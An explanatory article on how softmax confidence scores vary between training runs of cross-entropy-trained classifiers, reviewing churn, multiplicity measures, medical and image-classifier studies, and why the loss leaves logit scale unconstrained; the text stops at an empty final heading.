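# Run-to-run variation of softmax confidence in cross-entropy-trained classifiers, and what it does to decisions based on uncertainty

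## Softmax scores, training runs and how variation between runs is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient record, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets from labelled examples. For each input, the network gives every class a score between 0 and 1. The scores add up to 1, and people commonly read the largest as a measure of confidence in the answer. Training involves random choices, and two networks trained on the same data with the same procedure but different random choices can assign an input the same label but give that label very different scores.

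Five networks of this kind might all label the same photograph "cat", but with scores of 0.55, 0.68, 0.79, 0.91 and 0.97. Someone who saw only one of these scores could take the photograph for a borderline case or a clear one, depending on which network produced the score. These numbers are invented, but real networks behave in the same way. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) shows the outputs of five image classifiers, each right on about 76% of test images. Their probabilities differ considerably even on images that all five label correctly.

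### From logits to softmax scores

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. With n classes and logits z₁ to zₙ, the softmax score of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. A model's confidence on an input is the largest softmax score it gives that input.

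With two classes, the softmax score depends only on the difference d between the two logits, and the formula reduces to the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). If the only classes are "cat" and "dog", the five cat scores correspond to logit differences of 0.20, 0.75, 1.32, 2.31 and 3.48. The label depends only on the sign of d, which is positive in all five runs, while the score also depends on its size. The sigmoid flattens as it approaches 1. Between the first and second runs, d grows by 0.55 and the score by 0.13, but between the fourth and fifth, d grows by 1.16 and the score by only 0.06. Ranking inputs by the spread of their logits can therefore give a different order from ranking them by the spread of their scores.

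Training usually works by lowering the cross-entropy loss. For a single labelled example the loss is

loss = −ln(softmax score of the correct class)

If the photograph were a training example labeled "cat", its loss would be 0.60 in the first run and 0.03 in the fifth. Training changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss over all training examples.

There is a good theoretical reason to treat the resulting scores as probabilities. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule grades a probability forecast against the actual outcome, and it is proper if no forecast has a better expected grade than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected grade. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) recounts that much of the theory was developed for weather forecasting and prediction markets,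 where the aim was to give forecasters an incentive to report honestly. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) notes that the logarithmic score is strictly proper and is cross-entropy with the sign reversed.

For two classes the proof takes a few lines. Let q be the true probability that a photograph like this one shows a cat, and let p be the score. The expected loss is

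E(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of the expected loss, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is negative when p is below q, zero when p equals q and positive when p is above q, so the minimum is at p = q. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) works through a case with q = 0.7, in which reporting 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.764 and reporting the true probability of 0.7 gives 0.611.

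The five cat scores all differ, so at most one can equal q, and at least four of the runs did not give the value that minimises expected loss for this photograph. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns loss averaged over the true distribution of labels, because a training run averages loss over a finite set of examples that does not include new photographs.

### What differs between two runs

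A run is one complete training of a model. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, give a useful inventory of what can be random in it:

- **Initial weights.** Training has to start somewhere, and the usual starting point is a set of random numbers.
- **Data order.** The procedure shuffles the examples and works through them in small groups, called batches.
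- **Augmentation.** Many procedures alter the examples at random as they go, for instance by flipping or cropping images.
- **Random operations inside the network.** The best known is dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step.
- **Hardware arithmetic.** Some fast numerical libraries do not return exactly the same result each time.

A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, so the same seed reproduces the same initial weights, shuffling, augmentation and dropout. It does not fix the order in which graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers, which can vary. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits. Summers and Dinneen saw a difference of 0.003% in the output of a single operation. In the library they tested, users could switch this behaviour off, which reduced speed by around 15%, but could not control it with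 a seed.

Whether fixing the seed makes training repeatable depends on the set-up. Bhojanapalli and colleagues obtained identical networks on CPUs from runs with the same initial weights and data order, but on GPUs the weights of such runs diverged within 100 training steps. By contrast, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that training is exactly repeatable when the seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation are all fixed.

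Studies also differ in what they vary when they change the seed. Zech, Forde and Littman (*Individual predictions matter*, 2019) retrained a chest X-ray classifier 50 times, each with a different seed, but every run started from the same pre-trained weights, so the seed changed only the order of the data. In Miller and Blume's experiments (*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, 2026), the seed controlled both initial weights and data order. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, 2026) trained one pool of 100 networks that differed only in initial weights, another that differed only in data order, a third that differed only in dropout, and a fourth in which everything varied.

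Variation between runs is also easy to confuse with variation in how one trained model computes its answer. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers, then held each model and each text fixed and changed only the computing conditions. At full 32-bit precision, changing the shape of the batch changed no labels. In the 16-bit format bf16, the same kind of change shifted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points. Repeating a computation under identical conditions reproduced the logits bit for bit. A comparison of training runs therefore mixes the two kinds of variation unless all the runs are scored under the same computing conditions.

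### Measuring the spread for one input

Score variation is the spread of the softmax score for one input across runs. Researchers have summarised it in several ways, and the choice of measure matters. Here are five measures applied to the invented photograph, first to the "cat" scores and then to the "dog" scores of the same five runs (0.45, 0.32, 0.21, 0.09 and 0.03).

| Measure | Calculation | "Cat" | "Dog" |
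|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | typical distance of a score from the mean | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Coefficient of variation | standard deviation divided by the mean | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Log ratio | ln(largest score / smallest score) | 0.57 | 2.71 |
| ePIW | width of the central 95% of the scores | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| eDFR | share of pairs of runs on opposite sides of a threshold | 0.60 at a threshold of 0.80 | 0.60 at a threshold of 0.20 |

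Zech and colleagues used the first three for their X-ray classifier. They also ranked each score among all test-set scores for the same disease and recorded how far an image moved in that ranking between runs.

Relative measures of variation depend heavily on which class is measured. The last two columns of the table differ only in the class, yet the coefficient of variation more than triples and the log ratio rises almost fivefold. Both measures divide by a probability, which is small for an unlikely class. This sensitivity can be useful for rare diseases, where a risk that doubles from 1% to 2% may matter to a doctor. The average predicted probabilities of the 14 findings in the X-ray study ranged from 0.002 to 0.172, so even small absolute differences there produce large relative ones. The study's relative figures are therefore not comparable with a coefficient of variation for the winning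 class of an everyday image classifier.

Another weakness of the log ratio is that it uses only the two most extreme runs. Adding runs can increase it but never decrease it, so a value from 50 runs is not comparable with a value from five.

The empirical prediction interval width, or ePIW, is less exposed to this. Miller and Blume devised it for medical risk scores. It is the difference between two percentiles of one person's scores across runs:

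ePIW = (97.5th percentile) − (2.5th percentile)

For the cat photograph, interpolating between the five scores puts these percentiles at 0.964 and 0.563, a width of 0.40. The full range is 0.42, so trimming makes little difference with only five scores. Miller and Blume, by comparison, trained each model 100 times.

Their second measure, the empirical decision flip rate or eDFR, concerns decisions. Fix a threshold, count a score at or above it as "yes", and compare every run with every other run. With B runs there are B(B − 1)/2 pairs, and

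eDFR = (number of pairs that disagree) / (number of pairs)

Suppose a photo service files a picture automatically only if the cat score reaches 0.80. Two of the five runs pass and three do not, so 2 × 3 = 6 of the 10 pairs of runs disagree and the eDFR is 0.60. With a threshold of 0.60 the eDFR would be 0.40, and with a threshold of 0.50 it would be zero. The eDFR depends on both the input and the threshold, so an input with a wide spread of scores can still have an eDFR of zero if the threshold lies outside that spread.

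The eDFR formally runs from 0 to 1, but with many runs it cannot go much above 0.5. Disagreement is greatest when the runs split evenly, and even then only about half of all pairs disagree. With 100 runs, the maximum is 0.505. An eDFR of 0.45 therefore means that the decision is close to a coin toss, even though 55% of pairs agree.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a survey of 80 papers, sorts measures like these by whether they describe individuals or whole datasets, and by whether they are monotonic, meaning that removing a model can never increase them. The standard deviation is not monotonic. If the middle run, which scored 0.79, is removed, the standard deviation of the remaining four cat scores rises from 0.17 to 0.20, even though the highest and lowest scores stay the same.

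### Counting changed labels

Much of the research on retraining compares labels rather than scores. Churn is the share of inputs to which two models give different labels. The term comes from work on products that companies update regularly, and *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) still defines it for a model and a successor trained on modified data. Bhojanapalli and colleagues keep the data and architecture fixed and vary only the randomness of training, so the same churn percentage can mean quite different things in different papers.

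Accuracy limits churn but does not determine it. Two models can give different labels only where at least one of them is wrong, so churn cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Watson-Daniels and her co-authors give the example of one model with 90% accuracy and another with 91%. Churn can be as low as 1% if the second model is right wherever the first is, and it is 19% if the two are never wrong on the same input.

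The cat photograph contributes nothing to churn, since all five runs give it the same label. To see what churn leaves out, Bhojanapalli and colleagues introduced a soft version, surrogate churn. For each model, divide all the scores for an input by the largest one, so that the top class gets the value 1, and raise the results to a power α. Then add up the absolute differences between the two models over all classes and halve the sum. If p and r are the softmax scores of the two models, the contribution of one input is

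½ × Σₖ |(pₖ / max p)^α − (rₖ / max r)^α|

and surrogate churn is the average over inputs. As α grows, every value below 1 shrinks towards 0 and the measure turns into ordinary churn. In their experiments Bhojanapalli and colleagues set α to 1. The first and fifth cat runs then become (1, 0.82) and (1, 0.03), and the photograph contributes 0.39 where ordinary churn records 0.

Counts of changed labels can also overstate how far models disagree, as Hsu and Calmon (2022) argue in *Rashomon Capacity*. In their example, one model gives the two classes of an input scores of 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. The input counts fully towards churn because the labels differ, but it adds only 0.04 to surrogate churn because the scores are nearly the same. Hsu and Calmon conclude that researchers should measure the scores themselves.

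Two models whose scores fall just on either side of 0.50 disagree very little, but the difference still decides whether a person's loan application is refused. Label counts measure such differences in outcome. They are misleading as a measure of how far the scores moved, because they exaggerate small movements and, at least as seriously, can miss large ones. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) plots two classifiers with nearly equal loss that make the same yes-or-no prediction for every example, yet one puts a particular individual's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. The second classifier is a competing model for the same data, not a rerun with a new seed, so the example doesn't show how often retraining produces such a gap.

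### Predictive multiplicity

That example belongs to a wider field of research on predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines the term as the existence of competing models for the same problem that disagree about some individual cases. A model counts as competing if its error rate is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. The set of all such models is often called the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same events.

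Marx and colleagues measure ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model, and discrepancy, the largest share whose predictions would change if one switched to a single competing model. Their toy example has 100 points in four equal groups, arranged so that no straight line can separate the classes. The best linear classifiers get 75 points right, and four different ones reach that score. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%. Whichever of the four is in use, every point gets a different label from at least one of the other three, so ambiguity is 100%.

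Both measures originally applied to labels. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun extended them to probabilities by counting two risk estimates as conflicting when they differ by at least a chosen amount. Hsu and Calmon's Rashomon Capacity needs no cut-off. It measures how far the scores for one input spread around a common centre, with the models weighted to make that spread as large as possible. It ranges from 1, when all models give identical scores, to the number of classes. Treated as a complete set, the five cat scores have a capacity of about 1.15 out of a possible 2, while the pair at 0.49 and 0.51 has a capacity of 1.0002.

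Variation between seeds is narrower than predictive multiplicity. The Rashomon set contains every near-optimal model of a given type, including models that no ordinary training run would find. Retraining reaches only some of them, as Apicella and colleagues note about their own pools of 100 networks. Marx and colleagues warn that counts based on a sample of models may underestimate multiplicity. Ganesh and colleagues widen the set to include models produced by other developer choices, such as how to clean the data, which architecture to use and how to judge success. They treat the seed as the standard case of an arbitrary choice, because its effect on the model becomes visible only after training.

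The two ideas also call for different kinds of evidence. Multiplicity is about which models are possible, so one competing model that reverses a prediction is enough to show it, even if a developer would be very unlikely to train that model. Measuring variation between seeds requires knowing how often a result occurs. Three of the five cat runs fall below 0.80, for example, and with enough runs that fraction becomes an estimate of how likely the next retraining is to fall there too. A poor run counts towards this estimate if a developer might deploy it, but the Rashomon set excludes any run whose accuracy is outside the tolerance. Miller and Blume combine the two approaches by varying the seed and keeping only the runs whose overall performance is close to the best.

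## How much the scores vary in trained models

Only a few experiments have tracked the scores of individual inputs across many training runs, and most of the detailed ones concern medicine. Many more experiments count changed labels or compare the accuracy of whole runs. The measured variation ranges from a fraction of a percentage point to differences that move a patient from the middle of a risk ranking almost to the top, partly because studies measure it differently.

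### Fifty versions of one X-ray classifier

In 2019, Zech and colleagues made an early and unusually detailed measurement of run-to-run variation by training 50 chest X-ray classifiers that differed only in the order of their training data. Each was a rebuilt version of CheXNet, a model that scores 14 findings, such as pneumonia, as separate yes-or-no questions. To build each one, they started from DenseNet-121, an image network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on 78,468 X-rays. They tested all 50 classifiers on the same 22,433 X-rays.

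In relative terms, the scores for the same X-ray differed a great deal between runs. The coefficient of variation averaged 0.543. The mean log ratio of the highest of the 50 scores to the lowest was 2.45, corresponding to a ratio of about 11.6. On average, an X-ray's lowest and highest scores were 43 percentile points apart in the ranking of test images for that finding. One X-ray's pneumonia score was at the 48th percentile in one run and the 95th in another. Averaging the networks' scores in groups of ten reduced the variation considerably.

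The absolute changes were much smaller, as these five findings show.

| Finding | Mean score | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Highest score ÷ lowest | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 0.172 | 0.042 | 0.299 | 4.1 | 43% |
| Effusion | 0.128 | 0.033 | 0.523 | 11.2 | 31% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.046 | 0.022 | 0.723 | 24.4 | 47% |
| Pneumonia | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.403 | 6.5 | 45% |
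| Hernia | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.608 | 16.2 | 49% |

Most of these ratios compare one small probability with another, so a ratio of 11.6 usually doesn't mean that a score moved from 0.08 to 0.93. For hernia, the highest score is sixteen times the lowest, but the standard deviation is only a tenth of a percentage point. Infiltration has the largest standard deviation of all 14 findings, at about four percentage points.

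A finding's rarity only partly explains its coefficient of variation. Pneumonia has the second-lowest mean score of the 14 findings but also the second-lowest coefficient. The number of individual X-rays with scores close to zero matters more. For effusion, dividing the average standard deviation by the average score gives 0.26, half of the published 0.523. The published figure is higher because Zech and colleagues computed the coefficient for each X-ray and then averaged, so an X-ray with a negligible effusion score counts as much as one with an obvious effusion.

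The range of ranks avoids dividing by small numbers, but where thousands of scores are close to zero, a tiny change in one X-ray's score moves it past thousands of others. Hernia, for example, has the smallest standard deviation in the study but the widest range of ranks. The 2019 results are therefore strong evidence that retraining reorders patients and changes their relative risk, but weaker evidence that it changes probabilities by a large amount, at least for the average X-ray.

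### Why accuracy measures barely move

Medical studies usually judge a classifier by its AUC, which was far more stable than the individual scores. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with a finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without it. In Zech and colleagues' study, the second-lowest and second-highest of the 50 AUCs differed by 0.017 or less for 12 of the 14 findings. The difference was 0.023 for pneumonia, whose AUC averaged 0.760. Hernia had the largest difference, at 0.067, but only 42 of the test X-rays showed a hernia.

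An invented example shows how this can happen. Patients A and B have a disease, and patients C and D do not. One run gives A, B, C and D scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. Three of the four pairs of a sick and a healthy patient are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Another run gives the same patients 0.3, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. Three pairs are again in the right order, so the AUC is still 0.75, but every patient's score has changed by at least 0.4. With thousands of patients, such changes have little net effect on the AUC as long as each run separates the sick from the healthy about equally well. AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

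Networks with similar accuracy and churn can also differ in confidence. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, trained small networks to tell apart two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They trained 100 networks under each of several conditions and compared the logit differences on 4,000 test images. Two networks that were similar on both measures had visibly different distributions of logit differences. One had more images near zero, where the softmax score is close to 0.5. This comparison shows that one run can be less confident overall than another, but it does not measure how much the score of any one image changed.

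### Image classifiers and the sources of randomness

In 2021, Bhojanapalli and colleagues showed large differences in score between runs on selected ImageNet images. Their averages over ten runs better indicate how common such differences are. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, two runs gave different labels to an average of 15.2% of test images, a measure called churn. Surrogate churn, which uses scores instead of labels, was 35.0%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, churn was 5.7% and surrogate churn 6.4%.

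The CIFAR-10 result limits how widespread the variation could have been. An image that two confident networks label differently adds about 1 to surrogate churn before averaging, so the changed labels could account for most of the 6.4%. The other 94% of images contributed at most 0.07 each on average, so most scores changed little between runs. On ImageNet, scores probably changed much more on images whose labels stayed the same, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because surrogate churn adds up differences over all classes, and many small differences among 1,000 classes can produce a large total.

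Churn was also much higher among mistakes. On ImageNet it was 5.9% for correctly classified images and 44.8% for misclassified ones.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues then tested which random choices cause the disagreement. They trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 five times under each condition. On CPUs, with nothing held constant, churn was 8.0%. Giving all the runs the same initial weights reduced it to 5.7%, while fixing only the data order and augmentation left it at 7.9%. With all of these held constant, churn was zero on CPUs but 3.7% on GPUs, whose arithmetic can vary slightly between runs. Accuracy stayed close to 91.7% throughout. Surrogate churn followed the same pattern, falling from 9.2% to 6.7% with shared initial weights.

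Summers and Dinneen got a noticeably different result on the same image collection in the same year. They trained a 14-layer network 100 times for each source of randomness while holding the others constant. Two runs disagreed on 10.7% of labels when only the initial weights varied, 10.6% when only the data order varied, and 10.5% when only the GPU arithmetic varied. When everything varied together, they disagreed on 10.7%. The correlation between the logits of two runs was about 0.87 in every condition.

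They then made the smallest change they could before each run, altering one weight in the first layer by a single bit, or around 0.0000000005 in their example. Two such runs disagreed on 10.6% of labels. In one pair, accuracy differed by 0.2 percentage points after one pass through the data and by 10.4 points after three, although both networks ended near 90%.

Both experiments show that tiny differences can grow into different predictions, but their results conflict on whether a small disturbance produces all of the variation or only part of it. GPU arithmetic alone produced less than half of the total churn in one experiment and nearly all of it in the other. Length of training may explain some of this difference. Summers and Dinneen trained for 500 passes through the data. Banerjee and colleagues could distinguish the effects of different sources after two passes but not after 50. Neither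 of the 2021 experiments tested this explanation, and the networks also differed in depth and other settings.

The disagreement affects how to read Zech and colleagues' X-ray study, which varied only the data order. If Summers and Dinneen's result carries over, also changing the initial weights would have added little variation. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' figures suggest it could have added a good deal, and Zech and colleagues themselves thought the variation might have been wider.

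A more recent experiment with a language model is closer to Summers and Dinneen's result. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports three groups of five runs of a 300-million-parameter model. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Five runs per group are too few to rank these figures, and the loss is an average over a whole test set, so it doesn't measure how much individual scores varied between runs.

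### Seeds compared with new training data

It is natural to compare this variation with how much the scores would change if the model were trained on a different sample of data. Statisticians have long studied that kind of uncertainty, and nobody expects it to be zero. In March 2026, Miller and Blume published a direct comparison using simulated patients with five measured features, three of which affected their risk. Because the simulation sets each patient's true risk, they could group patients by it.

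In one condition they drew a new training set for each of 100 runs. In the other they kept one training set and changed only the seed. They scored the same 10,000 test patients each time. For patients whose true risk was between 0.4 and 0.5, these were the average ePIWs, the widths of the central 95% of a patient's scores:

| Model | Training cases | Only the seed changes | New training data |
|---|---|---|---|
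| Neural network, two hidden layers | 500 | 0.137 | 0.491 |
| | 5,000 | 0.093 | 0.154 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 500 | 0.107 | 0.389 |
| | 5,000 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Logistic regression, random batches | 500 | 0.083 | 0.240 |
| | 5,000 | 0.105 | 0.114 |
| Logistic regression, no randomness | 500 | 0 | 0.260 |
| | 5,000 | 0 | 0.081 |

With 500 training cases, the scores that Miller and Blume's two-layer network gave one patient spanned about 14 percentage points when the seed changed and 49 when the data were resampled. With 5,000 cases, the spans were 9 and 15 points. Miller and Blume describe the two effects in neural networks as "comparable in magnitude", which is reasonable for the larger training set but not for the smaller one, where the seed effect was little more than a quarter as large.

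A span of 14 points is still large for a choice that has nothing to do with the patient, and the usual performance figures don't show it. With 500 fixed training cases, the two-layer network's accuracy was 73.3%, with a standard deviation across runs of only 0.1 points.

More data reduced seed variation much less than it reduced sampling variation. Going from 500 to 5,000 cases cut the width for the two-layer network by 69% when the data changed and by 32% when only the seed changed. For patients with a true risk above 0.9, the seed-only width grew from 0.022 to 0.051. However, each seed-only figure comes from a single training set, so some of these differences may reflect the particular cases in that set.

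Seed variation also affects small, simple models, as the logistic regression rows show. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the features through a sigmoid, and in this set-up it has a single best solution. When Miller and Blume used a method without random steps, every run reached that solution and the width was zero. When they trained the same model on random batches, its width with 5,000 cases was 0.105, compared with 0.093 for the two-layer network, even though the logistic regression has six parameters and the network has 33,841. The runs must have stopped at slightly different points around the same solution. Some of the variation in the neural networks may have the same cause, and a better-tuned training procedure could reduce it.

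Miller and Blume repeated the comparison on records from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatments in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. Neural networks again varied more than logistic regression, and the widest spreads were among high-risk patients. They show the widths only in a plot.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, made a similar comparison for larger networks and reached the opposite result: the seed mattered more than the data. They measured disagreement by mutual information. Let H be the entropy of a set of class scores,

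H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

which is highest when all classes have the same score and zero when one class has a score of 1. Then

disagreement = H(average of the runs' scores) − average of the runs' H

If all runs give identical scores, the two terms are equal and the disagreement is zero. The five cat scores from the previous section average 0.78, which has an entropy of 0.527. Their separate entropies average 0.453, so the disagreement is 0.074.

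Jain and Bates made 25 versions of each training set by randomly weighting the examples, which imitates drawing a new sample. They trained 25 networks with different seeds on each version and another 25 on the original data, for a total of 650 networks. For ImageNet, they used ten instead of 25. They measured the variation due to the seed as the disagreement among networks trained on the same version. To measure the variation due to the data, they averaged the scores over seeds within each version and compared these averages across versions.

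On all four tasks, the data part was smaller than the seed part. It was 11% as large on CIFAR-10, 30% on ImageNet, 37% on a collection of news articles and 66% on a set of 900 skin images. The more usual way to imitate a new sample is to draw examples with replacement, which leaves some out. Doing this raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 24%.

Jain and Bates's results differ from Miller and Blume's by more than the percentages show, because the two studies use different scales. For two classes, Jain and Bates show that mutual information is approximately the variance of the score divided by 2p(1 − p), so it grows with the square of the spread. If the scores have a similar distribution in both of Miller and Blume's conditions, their widths of 0.137 and 0.491 correspond on this scale to a seed effect about 8% as large as the data effect, and their widths at 5,000 cases correspond to a seed effect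 36% as large. In Jain and Bates's experiments, the seed effect was 1.5 to 9 times the data effect.

The number of training examples cannot be the whole explanation. When Jain and Bates cut CIFAR-10 to 5% of its size, or 2,500 images, the data part was still only 21% of the seed part. But the tasks are very different, since a network has far more ways to fit photographs than to fit five numbers. Jain and Bates's CIFAR-10 networks were also rather weak. They trained for 15 passes and averaged 83% accuracy, compared with 94% for the 56-layer networks of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, and networks that stop training early may depend more on the seed. For now there is no general ratio between the two effects, so a developer who needs one would have to measure it on their own task.

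### Fine-tuned language models

Many text classifiers are made by fine-tuning a language model, which means taking a model already trained on a large body of text and training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five seeds on each of 13 standard tasks. For the classification tasks, they compared predicted labels rather than scores, so their results are about churn.

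Churn depended heavily on the task. It was about 2% for judging whether a film review is positive, 3% for judging whether a sentence answers a question, 21% for deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and 32% for choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event. Agreement tended to be higher on tasks with more training examples, but the correlation was only 0.41.

The highest figures partly reflect poor runs. On the cause-and-effect task, accuracy averaged 73% with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. (Zhou and colleagues call this figure a variance, but their formula takes the square root.) A spread this large suggests that some runs largely failed to learn the task. If so, the disagreement is real, but a developer would notice it by checking accuracy. The word-meaning task is a better example of hidden variation because a fifth of the labels changed while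 accuracy had a standard deviation of only 2.8 points.

Two of the published results cannot be correct as reported. Because error rates limit churn, an average accuracy of 98.8% on the CB task allows average churn of at most 2.4%, but the reported agreement of 91.6% implies 8.4%. On the MRPC task, Zhou and colleagues report an average accuracy of 90.3% but find two runs both right on only 52.3% of examples, when the minimum possible at that accuracy is 80.7%.

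Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024) did look at scores in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*. They study language models that classify table rows, such as loan applications, converted to text. In a demonstration with two invented features, they changed only the seed, and all the models reached similar loss and accuracy. But the models had scattered patches where the predicted class changed, even deep inside regions where a model ought to be confident, and the patches appeared in different places in each run. Hamman and colleagues conclude that a high score from one model does not guarantee that other runs will agree. Their definition of the problem also includes changed settings and small changes to the data, so the demonstration is their clearest evidence about seeds alone.

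### Model size and pretraining

Nearly all the classifiers described so far are small by current standards. In larger models, the predicted labels often vary less from run to run. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments on CIFAR-10, churn fell from 20.1% with a 6-layer network to 10.7% with 14 layers and 4.8% with 18. Some fall is to be expected, because the deeper networks make fewer mistakes and so have less room to disagree.

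As the networks became deeper, churn fell, but the correlation between runs' logits also fell, from 0.92 to 0.87 and then to 0.81. Falling churn is therefore not good evidence that outputs are converging. The softmax scores did not necessarily vary more, because the correlation covers the logits of all ten classes, including classes with almost no chance of being right, and large differences between logits can disappear where the softmax curve is flat.

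*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) finds that disagreement between networks, measured by mutual information, decreases as models get larger. The effect was visible even in small networks of different widths trained on handwritten digits. The proposed explanation is that a large network behaves somewhat like an average of many smaller ones.

The best evidence on scores comes from language models, which are classifiers in their own right. After each stretch of text, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a softmax score. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared these scores across five seeds for models with between 14 million and 410 million parameters. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for scores p and r from two runs is

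KL = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

It is zero when the scores are identical. Between the first and fifth cat runs it is 0.91.

On 4,662 tokens of test text, all the models began by giving nearly equal scores to every token. By about step 256 they had learned how common each token is, and scores became very similar across runs. Between steps 256 and 2,000 the models began to use the context, and the runs' scores diverged sharply, although every model's loss kept falling. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more similar again, while runs of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun.

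The average also hides differences between tokens. Scores for common tokens and for grammatical words such as "the" became stable. Scores for rare tokens varied more between runs at the end of training than at the start, before the models had learned anything.

One of the five seeds Fehlauer and colleagues used, seed 3, had a poor run at the largest size. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) finds that the 410-million-parameter models from seeds 3 and 4 are much further from the others, and attributes this to sudden jumps in loss during training. Seed 3 appears in four of Fehlauer and colleagues' ten pairs, which would make the largest models look less alike, so it cannot explain the finding that larger models converge more. A more serious limit is that current language models are many times larger than 410 million parameters,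 and the trend may or may not continue that far.

Pretraining does not remove the variation either. The X-ray classifiers and the fine-tuned language models all started from pretrained weights, and their scores or labels still changed with the seed. It is harder to establish whether pretraining reduces the variation, because none of these experiments compared scores from the same classifier trained with and without pretraining.

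Fine-tuning experiments may also underestimate the total variation, because they usually start every run from one shared pretrained model and so leave out any variation that arose during pretraining. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) tests this by pretraining a model with seven seeds and fine-tuning each result with 14 more. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in how well the 98 final models generalised. In a separate grid of 100 models, which combined ten sets of initial weights with ten data orders, reusing the weights or the data order of a successful run did not reliably produce another success. These results describe each model's overall performance, so they do not show how far individual scores moved, but they suggest that 50 runs from one pretrained model may cover only a small part of the range that training from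 scratch could have produced.

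## Why cross-entropy training does not fix the score of a new input

Cross-entropy does not prevent variation between runs, even though it is strictly proper, because training minimises it only over the training examples. Once a network labels all of those examples correctly, the loss sets no limit on the size of the logits.

### Scale and margin

A linear classifier, the simplest kind to analyse, multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. With two classes, this sum is the logit difference d. Let c be the length of the list of weights, treated as a vector, and let m be the sum that the same weights would give if their length were 1. Then

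d = c × m

The scale c is the same for every input. The margin m depends on the input and on the direction of the weight vector. For training examples, count the margin as positive when the label is right and negative when it is wrong. The cross-entropy loss of one example is then

loss = ln(1 + exp(−c × m))

Suppose a run labels every training example correctly, so that every margin m is positive. The derivative of an example's loss with respect to c is −m / (1 + exp(c × m)), which is negative whenever m is positive. Raising c from any value therefore lowers the loss on every example without changing any predicted label, so no finite scale c minimizes the loss.

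If every training example has a margin of 1, the average loss is 0.0067 at a scale of 5 and 0.00005 at a scale of 10. Both losses are close to zero, and both scales give the training examples the same labels. But a new photograph with a margin of 0.2 gets a cat score of 0.73 at a scale of 5 and 0.88 at a scale of 10.

A single misclassified training example is enough to stop the average loss from falling indefinitely as the scale grows. If 99 examples have a margin of 1 and one has a margin of −0.2, the average loss is lowest at a scale of about 6.4, because a very large scale produces a very large loss on the misclassified example. Examples that a model cannot fit therefore keep its scores moderate, and a model flexible enough to fit every training example no longer has this limit.

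This flexibility is easy to achieve. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard argument from linear algebra to show that some set of weights classifies every training example correctly if no training input is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many features as examples. This holds for any labels, even random ones. The argument about scale also applies to neural networks, because multiplying the weights and offsets of the last layer by ten multiplies every logit by ten.

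### What happens as training continues

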